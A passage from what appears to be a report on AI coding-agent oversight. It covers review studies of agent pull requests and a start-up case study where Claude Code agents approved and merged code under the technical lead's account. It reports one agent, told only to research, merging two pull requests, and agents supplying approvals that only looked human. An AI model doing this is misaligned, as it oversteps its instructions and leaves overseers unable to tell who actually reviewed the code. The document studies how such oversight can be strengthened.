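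A second review, of 24 trials that used rating scales instead of yes-or-no outcomes, also found substantial bias when assessors knew the treatment, according to Medical Xpress' *Clinical trials with nonblinded outcome assessors have high observer bias* (2013). For such scales, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference within trials of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is close to the smaller effects in the hiring experiments.

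### Why a larger study found no difference

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) reached a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, a study known as MetaBLIND. They used 142 meta-analyses, each combining trials that address the same question, and compared the trials with and without blinding within each one. For assessor blinding, they had 397 trials with outcomes that required some judgement, and found no average difference in estimated treatment effects between trials with blinded assessors and those without.

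In the table, a ratio below 1 means the new treatment looked better without blinded assessors. All four rows cover yes-or-no outcomes, though MetaBLIND also includes some rating-scale results converted into odds ratios.

| Comparison | Trials | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within trials, Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 21 | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Within trials, three studies pooled by Pitre and colleagues | 83 | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
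| Between trials, twelve studies pooled by Pitre and colleagues | 1,579 | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Between trials, MetaBLIND | 397 | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

MetaBLIND's interval overlaps with all the others, and a true ratio of about 0.9 would fit every row, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. But MetaBLIND's result can't be dismissed as a fluke, because several earlier comparisons between trials also found little effect from blinding assessors.

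The two designs can disagree because unblinded trials differ from blinded ones in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues give the example of trials designed to resemble everyday medical practice, which accept a wide range of patients and do less to ensure they follow the treatment. Such trials may be less likely to use blinding, and their treatments may work less well. If unblinded assessors multiply the odds ratio by 0.86, but the true odds ratios in their trials are 17% higher than in blinded trials, the two effects nearly cancel out (0.86 × 1.17 ≈ 1.01). A comparison within trials avoids this problem.

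However, another difference between trials should have made blinding look more important than it is. Trials without blinded assessors were also less likely to conceal which treatment the next patient would get, a flaw that tends to exaggerate benefits. Adjusting for this flaw hardly changed MetaBLIND's result.

Misclassification could also hide a real effect. Many trial reports don't make clear who was blinded, and blinded assessors sometimes guess the treatment. Both problems make the blinded and unblinded groups of trials more alike. MetaBLIND also left out any medical question for which every trial used blinding, and these may be the questions where researchers expected the most bias and so took the most care to blind assessors.

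Comparisons within trials have their own selection problem, because few researchers use both kinds of assessor and those who do may already suspect a bias. But these comparisons are better suited to testing whether knowing the treatment changes an assessor's judgement. Pitre and colleagues rate the evidence within trials as moderately certain and MetaBLIND's adjusted estimate as very uncertain. Their figure of 0.86 is probably the best available. If so, the typical exaggeration is 14%, well below the 36% in the earlier review. Even Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep using blinding where they can.

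### How much of this applies to judging an agent

Each change has a different amount of evidence behind it, and some are easier than others to imagine in an office.

| What changed | Evidence that it caused better judgement | Closest case with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator | Strong for the Gujarat package, unknown for this part alone | A goal-setter who picks her own reviewer |
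| Who pays the evaluator | Strong for the package; the timing of the jump gives weaker support for accuracy pay | A consultant who hopes for more work from the goal-setter |
| What the evaluator knows | Fairly strong within medical trials, though MetaBLIND found no average effect | A reviewer who compares two results without knowing which is the agent's |
| Whether someone rechecks the evaluator | Strong for the package, tentative for this part alone; the rating committees offer only a correlation | A second person who rereads some of the results that the reviewer accepted |

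The 80% fall in false reports is unlikely to carry over to overseeing AI agents. Gujarat's audits were so bad that they left much to improve, and many of the auditors were probably dishonest. A goal-setter who reads her agent's work in good faith has fewer false reports to eliminate. The medical trials are a closer comparison because most of their assessors presumably meant to be fair, and the bias there was much smaller.

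The bigger limitation is that the evaluators in Gujarat and in the medical trials applied a standard that somebody else had set. The auditors compared their readings with a legal limit and didn't have to ask whether the limit was right. The medical assessors didn't choose which outcome to measure. These experiments therefore test whether independence helps people report execution errors, and offer almost no evidence about specification errors. A reviewer whose only job was to confirm the size of the backlog would miss the support manager's mistake, even if the company assigned the reviewer at random, paid them centrally and rechecked their work.

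An advantage of blinding is that the goal-setter can remain the judge. A colleague could mix tickets the agent closed with some closed by support staff, remove the names, and ask the manager which customers got proper help. She would still know what she wanted for those customers, but she couldn't favour her own project unless she recognised the agent's writing style. To catch the mistake in her brief, she would need to see the customers' messages and judge whether each problem was solved, without knowing which tickets had counted towards her target.

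## Who directs and who reviews coding agents in practice

Without an experiment on people who judge their own agents, the next best evidence is what such people do at work. Programmers leave an unusually good public record of their work. For each pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), GitHub shows which accounts opened, commented on and merged it, but not who thought of the task.

Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a public dataset that covers five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It contains 932,791 pull requests, according to *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), but researchers mostly work with about 33,600 of them, from projects that at least 100 people have starred (bookmarked) on GitHub. Nearly all of these date from mid-2025. Studies that agree have often counted the same pull requests. The dataset also leaves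 out private repositories such as Bashi AI's.

### One developer per pull request

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from 2,361 projects by who took part in them. The pull requests came from Codex, Copilot and Claude Code between May and July 2025, and all had been merged or rejected. In 19,488 of them, one developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed code changes. Raida and Hou report this as 78.9%, but it is 77.1% of the full sample. Another 2,476 had one reviewer and no human commits. About one in nine involved two or more people.

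Other studies suggest that developers read and fix much less of the agent's code before merging it than this implies. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found a recorded human review in only 5,350 of the 33,596 pull requests in the AIDev subset. Even if all 5,350 were in Raida and Hou's sample, they would make up just 21% of it. In a separate collection of 9,427 agent pull requests up to August 2025, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found that developers accepted 74.1% without modifying them.

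The way Raida and Hou identified participants probably explains this. They counted anyone who merged, closed or commented on a pull request, and they treated a commit as human unless it carried an agent's name. Codex usually commits under its user's account, so a developer who instructed Codex and then merged its pull request may appear in the data as both reviewer and committer. The 78.9% figure is still good evidence that one person usually handles an agent's pull request alone, but it is weak evidence that this person checks it carefully.

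Often the person directing the agent has nobody else to review its work. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent pull requests, compared with 5.6 for medium-sized projects and 6.7 for large ones. These averages imply more pull requests than the study's total, so they can't be quite right, but small projects probably account for over half the sample. A few very busy small projects raise their group's average, since the median project in every size group had only one or two pull requests. Working alone was also the most common pattern in large projects, where colleagues were available.

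In *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida told Help Net Security that 81.2% of pull requests with a single reviewer were merged, compared with 80.3% of those with several people. These rates can't show whether a second person improves review, because reviewers with the same merge rate can differ in how many bad pull requests they accept. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 pull requests, 20 of them bad, and each merges 80. The first rejects exactly the 20 bad ones. The second rejects 20 good ones, so a quarter of what she merges is bad. The rates also cover different kinds of work, since people working alone mostly merged new features, while groups mostly handled fixes.

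### Reviews that leave a trace

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. For another 23%, the only reviewers were AI tools. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

In projects where the dataset also had pull requests written by people, 71% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. The extra reviews came from AI tools. People took part in reviewing about the same share of each, 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

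With these projects subtracted from the total, about 74% of the remaining agent pull requests had no recorded review, and people took part in only 10%. How much human attention a pull request gets therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote it. This comparison is rough because Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Review comments did differ depending on who had written the code. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues don't count such instructions as evaluation. That seems too strict, since someone who tells an agent to fix a bug has presumably noticed the bug. But the two roles do blend here, because the person who is supposed to judge the work is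 still directing it.

Some reviews also leave no trace in the record. A maintainer (someone who looks after a project) may read every line and merge the change without commenting, which looks the same as merging it unread. Even when there is a comment, it is hard to tell a careful approval from a thirty-second "looks good to me". Dautovi and Wu tried to measure checking more directly, by whether pull requests contained tests that fitted the change. Two people labelled 25 pull requests by hand as a reference, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If people can't agree on what counts as adequate checking, software that counts it automatically won't be reliable either.

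*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests created between December 2024 and September 2026. About 6.5% of the comments pointed to something outside the change, and the true share is probably higher because Farrag's method misses many references. For example, after an agent changed some documentation, a reviewer recommended highlighting a different function, which was already defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. A reviewer who has only the brief and the changed lines couldn't make such comments. They were more common in larger projects, and Farrag found a similar pattern for human-written pull requests.

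Review may also be getting more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests without any review fell over the period it studied, but the share of projects in which agent pull requests were reviewed only by their own authors fell much less.

### Whose name is on the work

Determining whether the same person sets the goal and judges the result requires knowing who asked for the change. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) comes closest to examining this. It classifies 29,585 finished pull requests from AIDev, over 90% of them from April to September 2025, by their "initiator" and "approver".

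The account that merged a pull request counts as its approver, and it nearly always belonged to a person. Automated accounts merged 54 pull requests (0.24%), and a person had already reviewed 33 of those. In mid-2025, agents hardly ever approved their own work, so these projects mostly satisfied the rule that whoever does the work shouldn't also accept it.

The initiator is a less useful measure because it means the account that made the first commit. Agents initiated at least 96% of the pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people initiated at least 95.6% of those from Codex and Claude Code. Chung and Hassan see two working styles here, one where the agent takes the initiative and one where the person directs it. But a developer who asks Copilot to fix a bug has set the goal, even though Copilot makes the first commit. If she gives Codex the same request, she may count as the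 initiator without having written any code. The measure may therefore reflect how each product labels its commits more than who decided what to build.

The account name also affects who counts as an outside reviewer. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' pull requests with 174,567 human-written ones from the same projects and period. It counts how many went through without feedback from any person other than the one who opened the pull request. It also measures how much of the existing code each person had written, which it calls ownership.

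| Who opened the pull request | Number merged | Merged without feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 2% |
| Person using an agent, top half of code owners | 4,953 | 61% |
| Person using an agent, lower half of code owners | 692 | 58% |
| Person using an agent, owns no code | 13,618 | 87% |
| Person without an agent, top half of code owners | 54,261 | 15% |
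| Person without an agent, lower half of code owners | 5,385 | 23% |
| Person without an agent, owns no code | 80,396 | 23% |

Part of the large gap between 2% and the other figures for agents comes from whose name is on the pull request. A comment from the person who requested the pull request counts as outside feedback if Copilot opens it under its own name, but not if Codex opens it under the requester's name. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot avoids this problem by not counting the requester's approval, whatever name is on the pull request.

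The 87% is the study's most alarming figure, because people who have never written any of a project's code are the ones whose work most needs a second look. Their pull requests also went through fastest, in about four hours on average, while people who owned no code and used no agent waited 3.7 days. (The paper's summary gives roughly 80% for non-owners, but that is close to the figure for everyone who used an agent.)

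However, many of these people may not be newcomers. Merging a change normally requires permission to edit the project, which strangers seldom have. Gao and colleagues didn't link different usernames belonging to the same person, so some project leaders could have been recorded as owning nothing. They also measured ownership just before each project's first agent pull request, so someone who joined later and wrote a lot of code would still count as a non-owner. Another possible explanation, which Gao and colleagues suspect, is that the tasks were easy. The figures show that a lot of agent-written code is merged without a second person commenting on it, but they are weaker evidence that projects accept outsiders' work with little scrutiny.

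Few projects seem to have chosen to work this way. Gao and colleagues looked at 145 projects whose documents mentioned agents or related keywords, and only 19 had any guidance on using coding agents. Most of that guidance covered disclosing AI use, and none of the examples they quote specifies who should approve the result.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* provides the closest measure of self-review. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only human reviewer was the pull request's own author, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Exactly one other person reviewed 4.6% of agent pull requests and 18.7% of human-written ones.

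*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also points out that the same data support a more optimistic interpretation. If the agent is the author, then the person who invoked it is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common than it was when people wrote the code. This interpretation is correct for execution errors, because the person who invoked the agent didn't write the code and can look at it fresh, which helps her catch them. The less optimistic interpretation is correct for specification errors, because she chose the task and can't look at it in the same way.

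### How developers brief their agents and check the results

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the interviews may reflect that company's habits.

These developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. Some maintained a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete, though others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent, questioned it and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. If the plan still wasn't right, one developer would write the central code himself and let the agent do the rest.

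The developers had trouble judging how much to spell out, and often couldn't tell beforehand which details an agent would need. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent will write code for exactly that stop, when the developer wants a setting for how long to stop. Another found himself telling agents to use Python in projects where that was obvious. Some wondered when explaining became more work than doing the task themselves.

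Because developers had put so much effort into the plan, they tended to judge the result by it. Several read the plan closely and treated it as a reliable account of what the agent had done, without going through the code. This kind of review can miss places where the agent departed from the plan. It also can't reveal a mistake in the plan, which the reviewer helped write. Planning together probably prevents many specification errors, since a developer who has to discuss the details will notice some gaps, but the review is likely to miss any errors that remain.

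Developers also relied heavily on tests. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. That is hard to guarantee. When an agent writes the tests from the same brief as the code, the tests can pass because both contain the same mistake.

Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would ask him how the code worked. People were more relaxed about prototypes and trusted agents more in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

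*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger survey, found similar habits. It covered 203 developers in August and September 2026, long after most of the AIDev pull requests. When reviewing agents' code, 63% compared it with the requirements and 56% looked through the changed lines, but only 21% relied on another developer. Half required an additional human review for high-risk changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

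The survey also covers decisions that don't appear in the pull request. While an agent works, it may ask permission to run a command, open a file of passwords or change a live database. Approving such a step is a small release decision, because rejecting the pull request afterwards won't restore deleted data. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), possibly because they use agents more in ways the survey couldn't adjust for.

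Developers usually stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, a reason given by 65%. This favours leaving the goal-setter in charge during the work, since someone else might not realise that the agent had misunderstood. More than half also wanted the agent to stop and ask when its instructions were ambiguous, which would catch some faults in the brief before anyone has to judge the result.

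Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people answered too quickly, and their sample isn't representative of developers in general. The habits described are also self-reported, and developers in METR's trial misjudged even how long their own work took.

### What reviewers ask of someone else's agent

Developers say they are much stricter when they review other people's AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

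| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases personally | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Often stops reviewing because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65% of reviewers had less initial trust in AI-written code. When deciding how far to trust it, more of them considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent (57.5%) than the reputation of the tool (32.3%). So many reviewers judge the code partly by who set the goal. They want to know that somebody competent asked for the change, understands it and will look after it.

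Reviewers often found that the person who had prompted an agent couldn't help much. To clarify difficult logic, 70.9% would ask the author of human-written code, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted an agent. Of those who explained why AI-written pull requests were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, and about 30% said that the intent behind the code was unclear or that the submitter might not understand it. One wrote that there was "no author intent to appeal to". Outside reviewers looking for specification errors face the same problem, because they can't check a brief that nobody has shared with them.

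These strict answers are hard to reconcile with the public record, in which most agent code has no recorded human review. The two probably differ partly because they describe different people. Rahman and colleagues recruited many respondents from among developers who had posted review comments, whereas much of the public record consists of people merging work they had requested themselves. If so, this suggests that people who did not request an agent's work scrutinise it more than those who did.

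But people may claim to be stricter than they are. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept changes labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complicated code made them more likely to accept incorrect changes.

### Defects after the merge

The most important question is whether code turns out worse when the person who requested it also approves it. None of these studies tracks defects or reverts by type of reviewer, though several come close.

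*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how many the projects reverted, or undid. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human-written ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents' revert rates were indistinguishable from the human rate.

Chung and Hassan found that only about 11% of Codex's pull requests passed through a review stage, compared with 90% of Copilot's. Codex's low reversal rate might therefore suggest that self-approved code is not much worse, but Codex users may have chosen easier tasks or worked in different kinds of projects. When Chung and Hassan compared the two types of tool within 34 projects that used both, part of the difference in review reversed, so the project's own rules seem to matter as well as the tool.

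Reversals are also a poor measure of mistakes, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns, because a project may undo a good change during a redesign. With self-review in a one-person project, the person who must notice an error before it can be reverted is the same person who missed it the first time. A low reversal rate could therefore mean that the code is good or that nobody has looked again.

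The same weakness affects *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that had told its developers to double their output. After merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week than after other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have just been busier. After adjustment, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The study counted only fixes by the original author and didn't compare types of reviewer.

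Other studies compare reviewers but only track whether pull requests were merged. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 68.4% of pull requests that only people had reviewed and 45.2% of those that only AI tools had reviewed. The AI tools left comments without approving or rejecting anything, so many of these pull requests may have gone unmerged because no person took an interest. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make software run faster. A third party had reviewed about two-fifths of both the merged and the rejected attempts, but had approved only 28% of the merged ones.

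A better study would record who requested and who approved each change, then compare similar changes within the same project. It should count problems reported by users and other developers, because the person who approved the change may never notice them. It would need to handle specification errors separately, since a feature that works as requested but that nobody needed may never produce a bug report.

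## A company where the two-person rule was met but one person stood behind it

Public records of agents' code don't show who asked for a change or who decided to accept it. A company can find out more by comparing those records with its agents' saved transcripts. Manji did this at Bashi AI, the London start-up where he was technical lead and directed many of the agents. The other two members of the engineering team were software engineers who reviewed code and wrote it with their own agents.

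Bashi's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Prospective clients asked how the company protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 security audit. It would have to explain to the auditor how code changes reached the product. Bashi chose to have a second person review each change, though SOC 2 doesn't require this, and planned to show the auditor the approvals as evidence.

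### How a change got its approval

Between 21 July and 16 October 2026 the team merged 786 pull requests, and Manji links 657 of them (84%) to agents. All the agents ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. None had its own GitHub account, so they worked through people's accounts.

When a change came from one of the engineers, it typically went through these steps:

1. The engineer, usually with an agent's help, wrote the code and opened a pull request from the engineer's account.
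2. Automated tests ran on the code.
3. One of the lead's agents reviewed the change and checked that the tests had passed.
4. The same agent approved the change through the lead's account, and GitHub recorded an ordinary approval by the lead.
5. Another of the lead's agents merged the change, also through his account.

When the lead wanted a change, he wrote a brief, his agents wrote the code and opened the pull request from his account, and one of the engineers' accounts approved it.

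Bashi's rule was that a change could enter the main version of the code only after an account other than the author's had approved it and the tests had passed. For the first ten weeks administrators could merge without an approval, and only 103 of 391 merges had both. From 3 October all 263 merges into the main version did. (These figures leave out routine updates by a bot.)

| Account that opened the pull request | Account that approved it | Merges from 3 October |
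|---|---|---|
| The lead's, used by his agents | An engineer's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's | The lead's, used by an agent | 71 |

In the 71 cases, 27% of the total, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted in the lead's name. If the lead never looked at a change, the engineer who opened it was the only person behind it. Even the engineer may not have read all of it, since at least 57 of the 71 changes were partly an agent's work. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product.

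The 185 changes come closer to separating goal-setting from evaluation, because the lead wrote the brief and an engineer's account approved the result. But the engineers worked for him, so they weren't independent of the person who set the goal. He also set the team's priorities, and his account opened or approved 256 of the 263 changes. One person can therefore dominate what a company builds even when every change involves a second account.

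### Who decided?

Manji may have decided some of the 71 approvals himself. He writes that he sometimes decided to accept a change and had an agent submit the approval, and at other times left the decision to an agent he had told to look for faults. He didn't record which was which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 were his own decisions.

The evidence that agents submitted the approvals is much stronger. Manji searched about 2,240 transcript files for approval commands and matched them to GitHub's records. In the last three weeks of the study, his account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and he matched every approval to an agent's command. He checked 15 of the matches by hand, and all were correct. He had transcripts only from his own computer, so he couldn't check the engineers' 259 approvals this way.

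Most of the agents' approvals went through a script that approved a change only if its tests had passed. Bashi's rule already required passing tests, so the approval added a safeguard only if the agent or the lead had reviewed the change well. The transcripts contain the agent's review but can't show whether the lead read the code.

It is also hard to tell how carefully the engineers reviewed changes. On 14 October one of them approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of several hundred characters. An agent then combined them, and about 40 minutes later the engineer approved the combined change, which covered 1,325 lines in 56 files. The engineer might have read everything beforehand and approved it all at once, or might have relied on reviews that agents had drafted.

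Bashi could not have solved this by keeping better GitHub logs. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of the published documents of four coding agents and the platform controls around them, found that GitHub's audit log has a field for whether an AI agent performed an action, but none for what a reviewer assessed. The AI agent field presumably wouldn't have helped at Bashi either, because the agents there used people's accounts.

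Agents commonly act under a person's name. According to Farrag and Saber, Claude Code posts its replies to reviewers under the user's GitHub name, and only a label in the text shows that the agent wrote them. Copilot instead lists the agent as the author of its commits and the person as co-author.

### What the engineers looked for

Manji asked the two engineers to rate, out of 5, how far they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line when reviewing agents' work. One answered 3 and the other 4. The engineer who answered 3 used review agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. Manji points out that someone who only checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

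Both engineers thought review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it. One compared agents' claims with real financial data or ran the same test several times, and found a test that had passed in the automated system but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer. The other tried boundary values, the extreme inputs at which software often breaks, and thought that reading only the changed lines, "like a model would", added little.

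This makes sense, because real data doesn't depend on assumptions two agents may share. But most of the engineers' examples were about whether the code worked, and testing boundary values won't show that clients never needed a feature.

Just after the study ended, one engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that somebody fix a figure that could be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded ordinary ones, and both changes were merged without the fix. A formal request for changes would have been safer, because a condition written in a comment is easy to miss when the merging agent checks only for an approval.

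Neither engineer always knew whether a person or an agent had prepared a change, and they rated their knowledge at 2 and 3 out of 5. The 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues valued clear statements of who owned AI-written code and where it came from, so the wish for this information isn't unique to Bashi.

### A case report by the person in charge

Manji both set up this arrangement and evaluated it. He chose which incidents to record and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. The two engineers answered questions from their own manager, who could probably guess who had written what. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

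Still, his main finding is embarrassing for him, and it rests mostly on counts that are hard to interpret in his favor. An engineer could rerun his analysis of the approvals, which he says would be a stronger check. The engineers' answers deserve less weight because there are only two of them.

The 27% figure is weak evidence about other companies because it covers two weeks at a three-person team that was building a new product and had only just begun to enforce its rule. The case does show that a company can follow a two-person rule perfectly and still be unable to prove that a second person looked.

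Manji doesn't report whether the 71 changes had more defects than the others. Farrag and Saber cite research by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects, which found more defects after release in components whose changes had received little participation from reviewers. This is a reason to worry about minimal review, but it is only a correlation and predates coding agents.

### Separate identities and approval rights

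Manji's first remedy is to give agents their own identities, so that the record shows when an agent acted. This isn't enough by itself, because on GitHub an agent that can open pull requests under its own identity can also submit reviews, so it could still supply the required approval.

He therefore also recommends reserving approval rights for people. A project can list "code owners", those responsible for each part of the code, and require one of them to approve changes. If the list contains only people, agents can still point out faults, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule.

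The company also needs a record of who decided. If an agent writes "the lead agreed to this", the company has only the agent's claim. Manji suggests that the person approve the change directly, through a login that no agent can use. He also thinks a team should state what an approval means. At Bashi, by one engineer's account, it meant that the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but not necessarily that anyone had read every line.

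The agents' credentials at Bashi also gave them access to the settings that enforced the approval rule, so Manji recommends that only people be able to change those settings. Written instructions did not reliably limit what the agents did. In August, an agent told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests, and the team found out from a routine query rather than from the agent. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35 of them existed only as text.

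These remedies would take some of the lead's time. His account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests in 15 working days, or nearly six a day. If he spent ten minutes on each, he would need about an hour a day. That seems manageable, though ten minutes may be too little for a large change, and the number of pull requests would grow as the engineers ran more agents.

Bashi hadn't applied these remedies when Manji finished the paper, three days after the study ended. Agents still used his account. He planned to give them their own identities before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals the agents had submitted.

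Giving the agents separate identities would create a new problem for Bashi. While the lead's agents use his account, GitHub treats him as the author of their pull requests, so Bashi's rule stops him from approving them. If the agents opened pull requests under their own names, his approval would count, and he could write a brief, let an agent do the work and approve the result without involving an engineer. A list of human code owners wouldn't prevent this, because he would presumably be on it.

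### GitHub's rule for whoever asked

GitHub faced the same problem with Copilot's coding agent, which opens pull requests under its own name, so GitHub doesn't count approval from the person who requested the pull request. The rule was stricter during the agent's public preview, when GitHub said that users who started a pull request by assigning an issue, such as a bug report, to Copilot wouldn't be able to approve it at all.

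If the person who asked Copilot for the code also set the goal, GitHub's rule requires at least one evaluator (*e*) who is not the goal-setter (*g*), so that *e* ≠ *g*. Farrag and Saber report that the rule's stated reason is to preserve the controls that companies expect from required approvals. Without it, a developer could get around a colleague's review by asking Copilot to write the code. GitHub doesn't seem to have introduced the rule out of concern about badly chosen goals.

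GitHub can enforce the rule because it records who asked for the work. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that every Copilot commit lists as co-author the developer who assigned the task or requested the pull request. Since June 2026, lists of changes in new software releases have also credited that developer, according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). If Bashi gave its Claude Code agents their own accounts, GitHub wouldn't automatically record whose brief they were following. Bashi would have to record who asked for each change and write its own check to exclude that person's approval.

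The person who asks for a change also isn't always the one who wanted it. If a manager tells an engineer to have Copilot build a feature, the engineer is the requester, so the manager can approve the change. Even if the rule had covered Claude Code, it wouldn't have blocked Bashi's 71 approvals, because the changes came from the engineers' accounts and the approvals came from the lead's.

The other approver does not have to be a person either, a problem that is older than AI agents. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop developers from using its automation service, GitHub Actions, to supply an approval that should have come from a colleague. It still allowed such approvals by default to avoid disrupting existing projects.

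In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic code reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. In September, when GitHub let administrators count Copilot's approvals, it also let them limit which files Copilot could approve. GitHub's announcements don't make clear whether Copilot's approval can count on a change that Copilot wrote. If it can, a developer could have Copilot write and approve a change, then merge it without a second person looking, even though the rule would have excluded the developer's own approval.

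Anthropic leaves more of the choice to its customers. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that reads a policy file, which specifies for each part of the code how many people must approve changes and whether Claude may approve them. A company might require two people for billing code but one for test data. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that the tool is part of Claude Ship, a set of review agents that Anthropic released in beta in November 2026.

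The author of a change can count as one of the people the policy requires to accept it. If the policy requires only one person, the author can accept the change alone. If it requires none, a bot's pull request can merge before anyone has looked at it. Anthropic also warns that Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the policy requires a review. Companies that want a second person can write a rule requiring someone who isn't an author.

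This flexibility is reasonable because a mistake in test data usually matters less than a mistake in a customer's bill. But somebody has to decide which changes need a second person. Anyone who can merge the policy file can turn the tool on. In a team as small as Bashi's, that could easily be the technical lead whose own agents the policy covers.

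## What regulators and control standards ask for

Regulators have not settled who may accept an agent's work. Several official texts contain rules about who should check what, but they disagree, and most were written for statistical models, user accounts or cameras rather than for a manager overseeing an agent. Most separate whoever does the work from whoever checks it, but few come close to separating the evaluator from the person who set the goal.

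### Bank models and the people with a stake in them

Banks use models for many purposes, such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which covered how banks should check these models. Under this guidance, the staff who validated a model were generally supposed to have had no part in developing or using it and no stake in whether it passed.

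SR 11-7 was unusual in excluding a model's users from evaluating it. The developer corresponds to the doer, but the user is often the part of the business that wanted the model, such as a mortgage department that hopes to approve more loans. SR 11-7 therefore came closer than most official rules to separating the goal-setter from the evaluator. A bank that applied this rule to its support department wouldn't have let the manager judge her own agent.

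The regulators sensibly made an exception for validation work that developers and users might be the best people to do, provided that an independent party critically reviewed that work and did some checks of its own. This lets a bank use their knowledge without leaving the final judgment to them.

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", which the regulators defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. Other rules about checking often leave out influence, but that was all Wells Fargo's internal investigators lacked in 2004, when they correctly identified the bank's sales goals as a problem and could not get them changed.

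Incentives roughly match what this report calls stake, and influence is partly a matter of authority. Nothing on the list directly covers shared assumptions, but the regulators also wanted validators to examine the judgement behind a model's design and to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. That comparison still depends on choosing the right outcome, which the support manager hadn't done.

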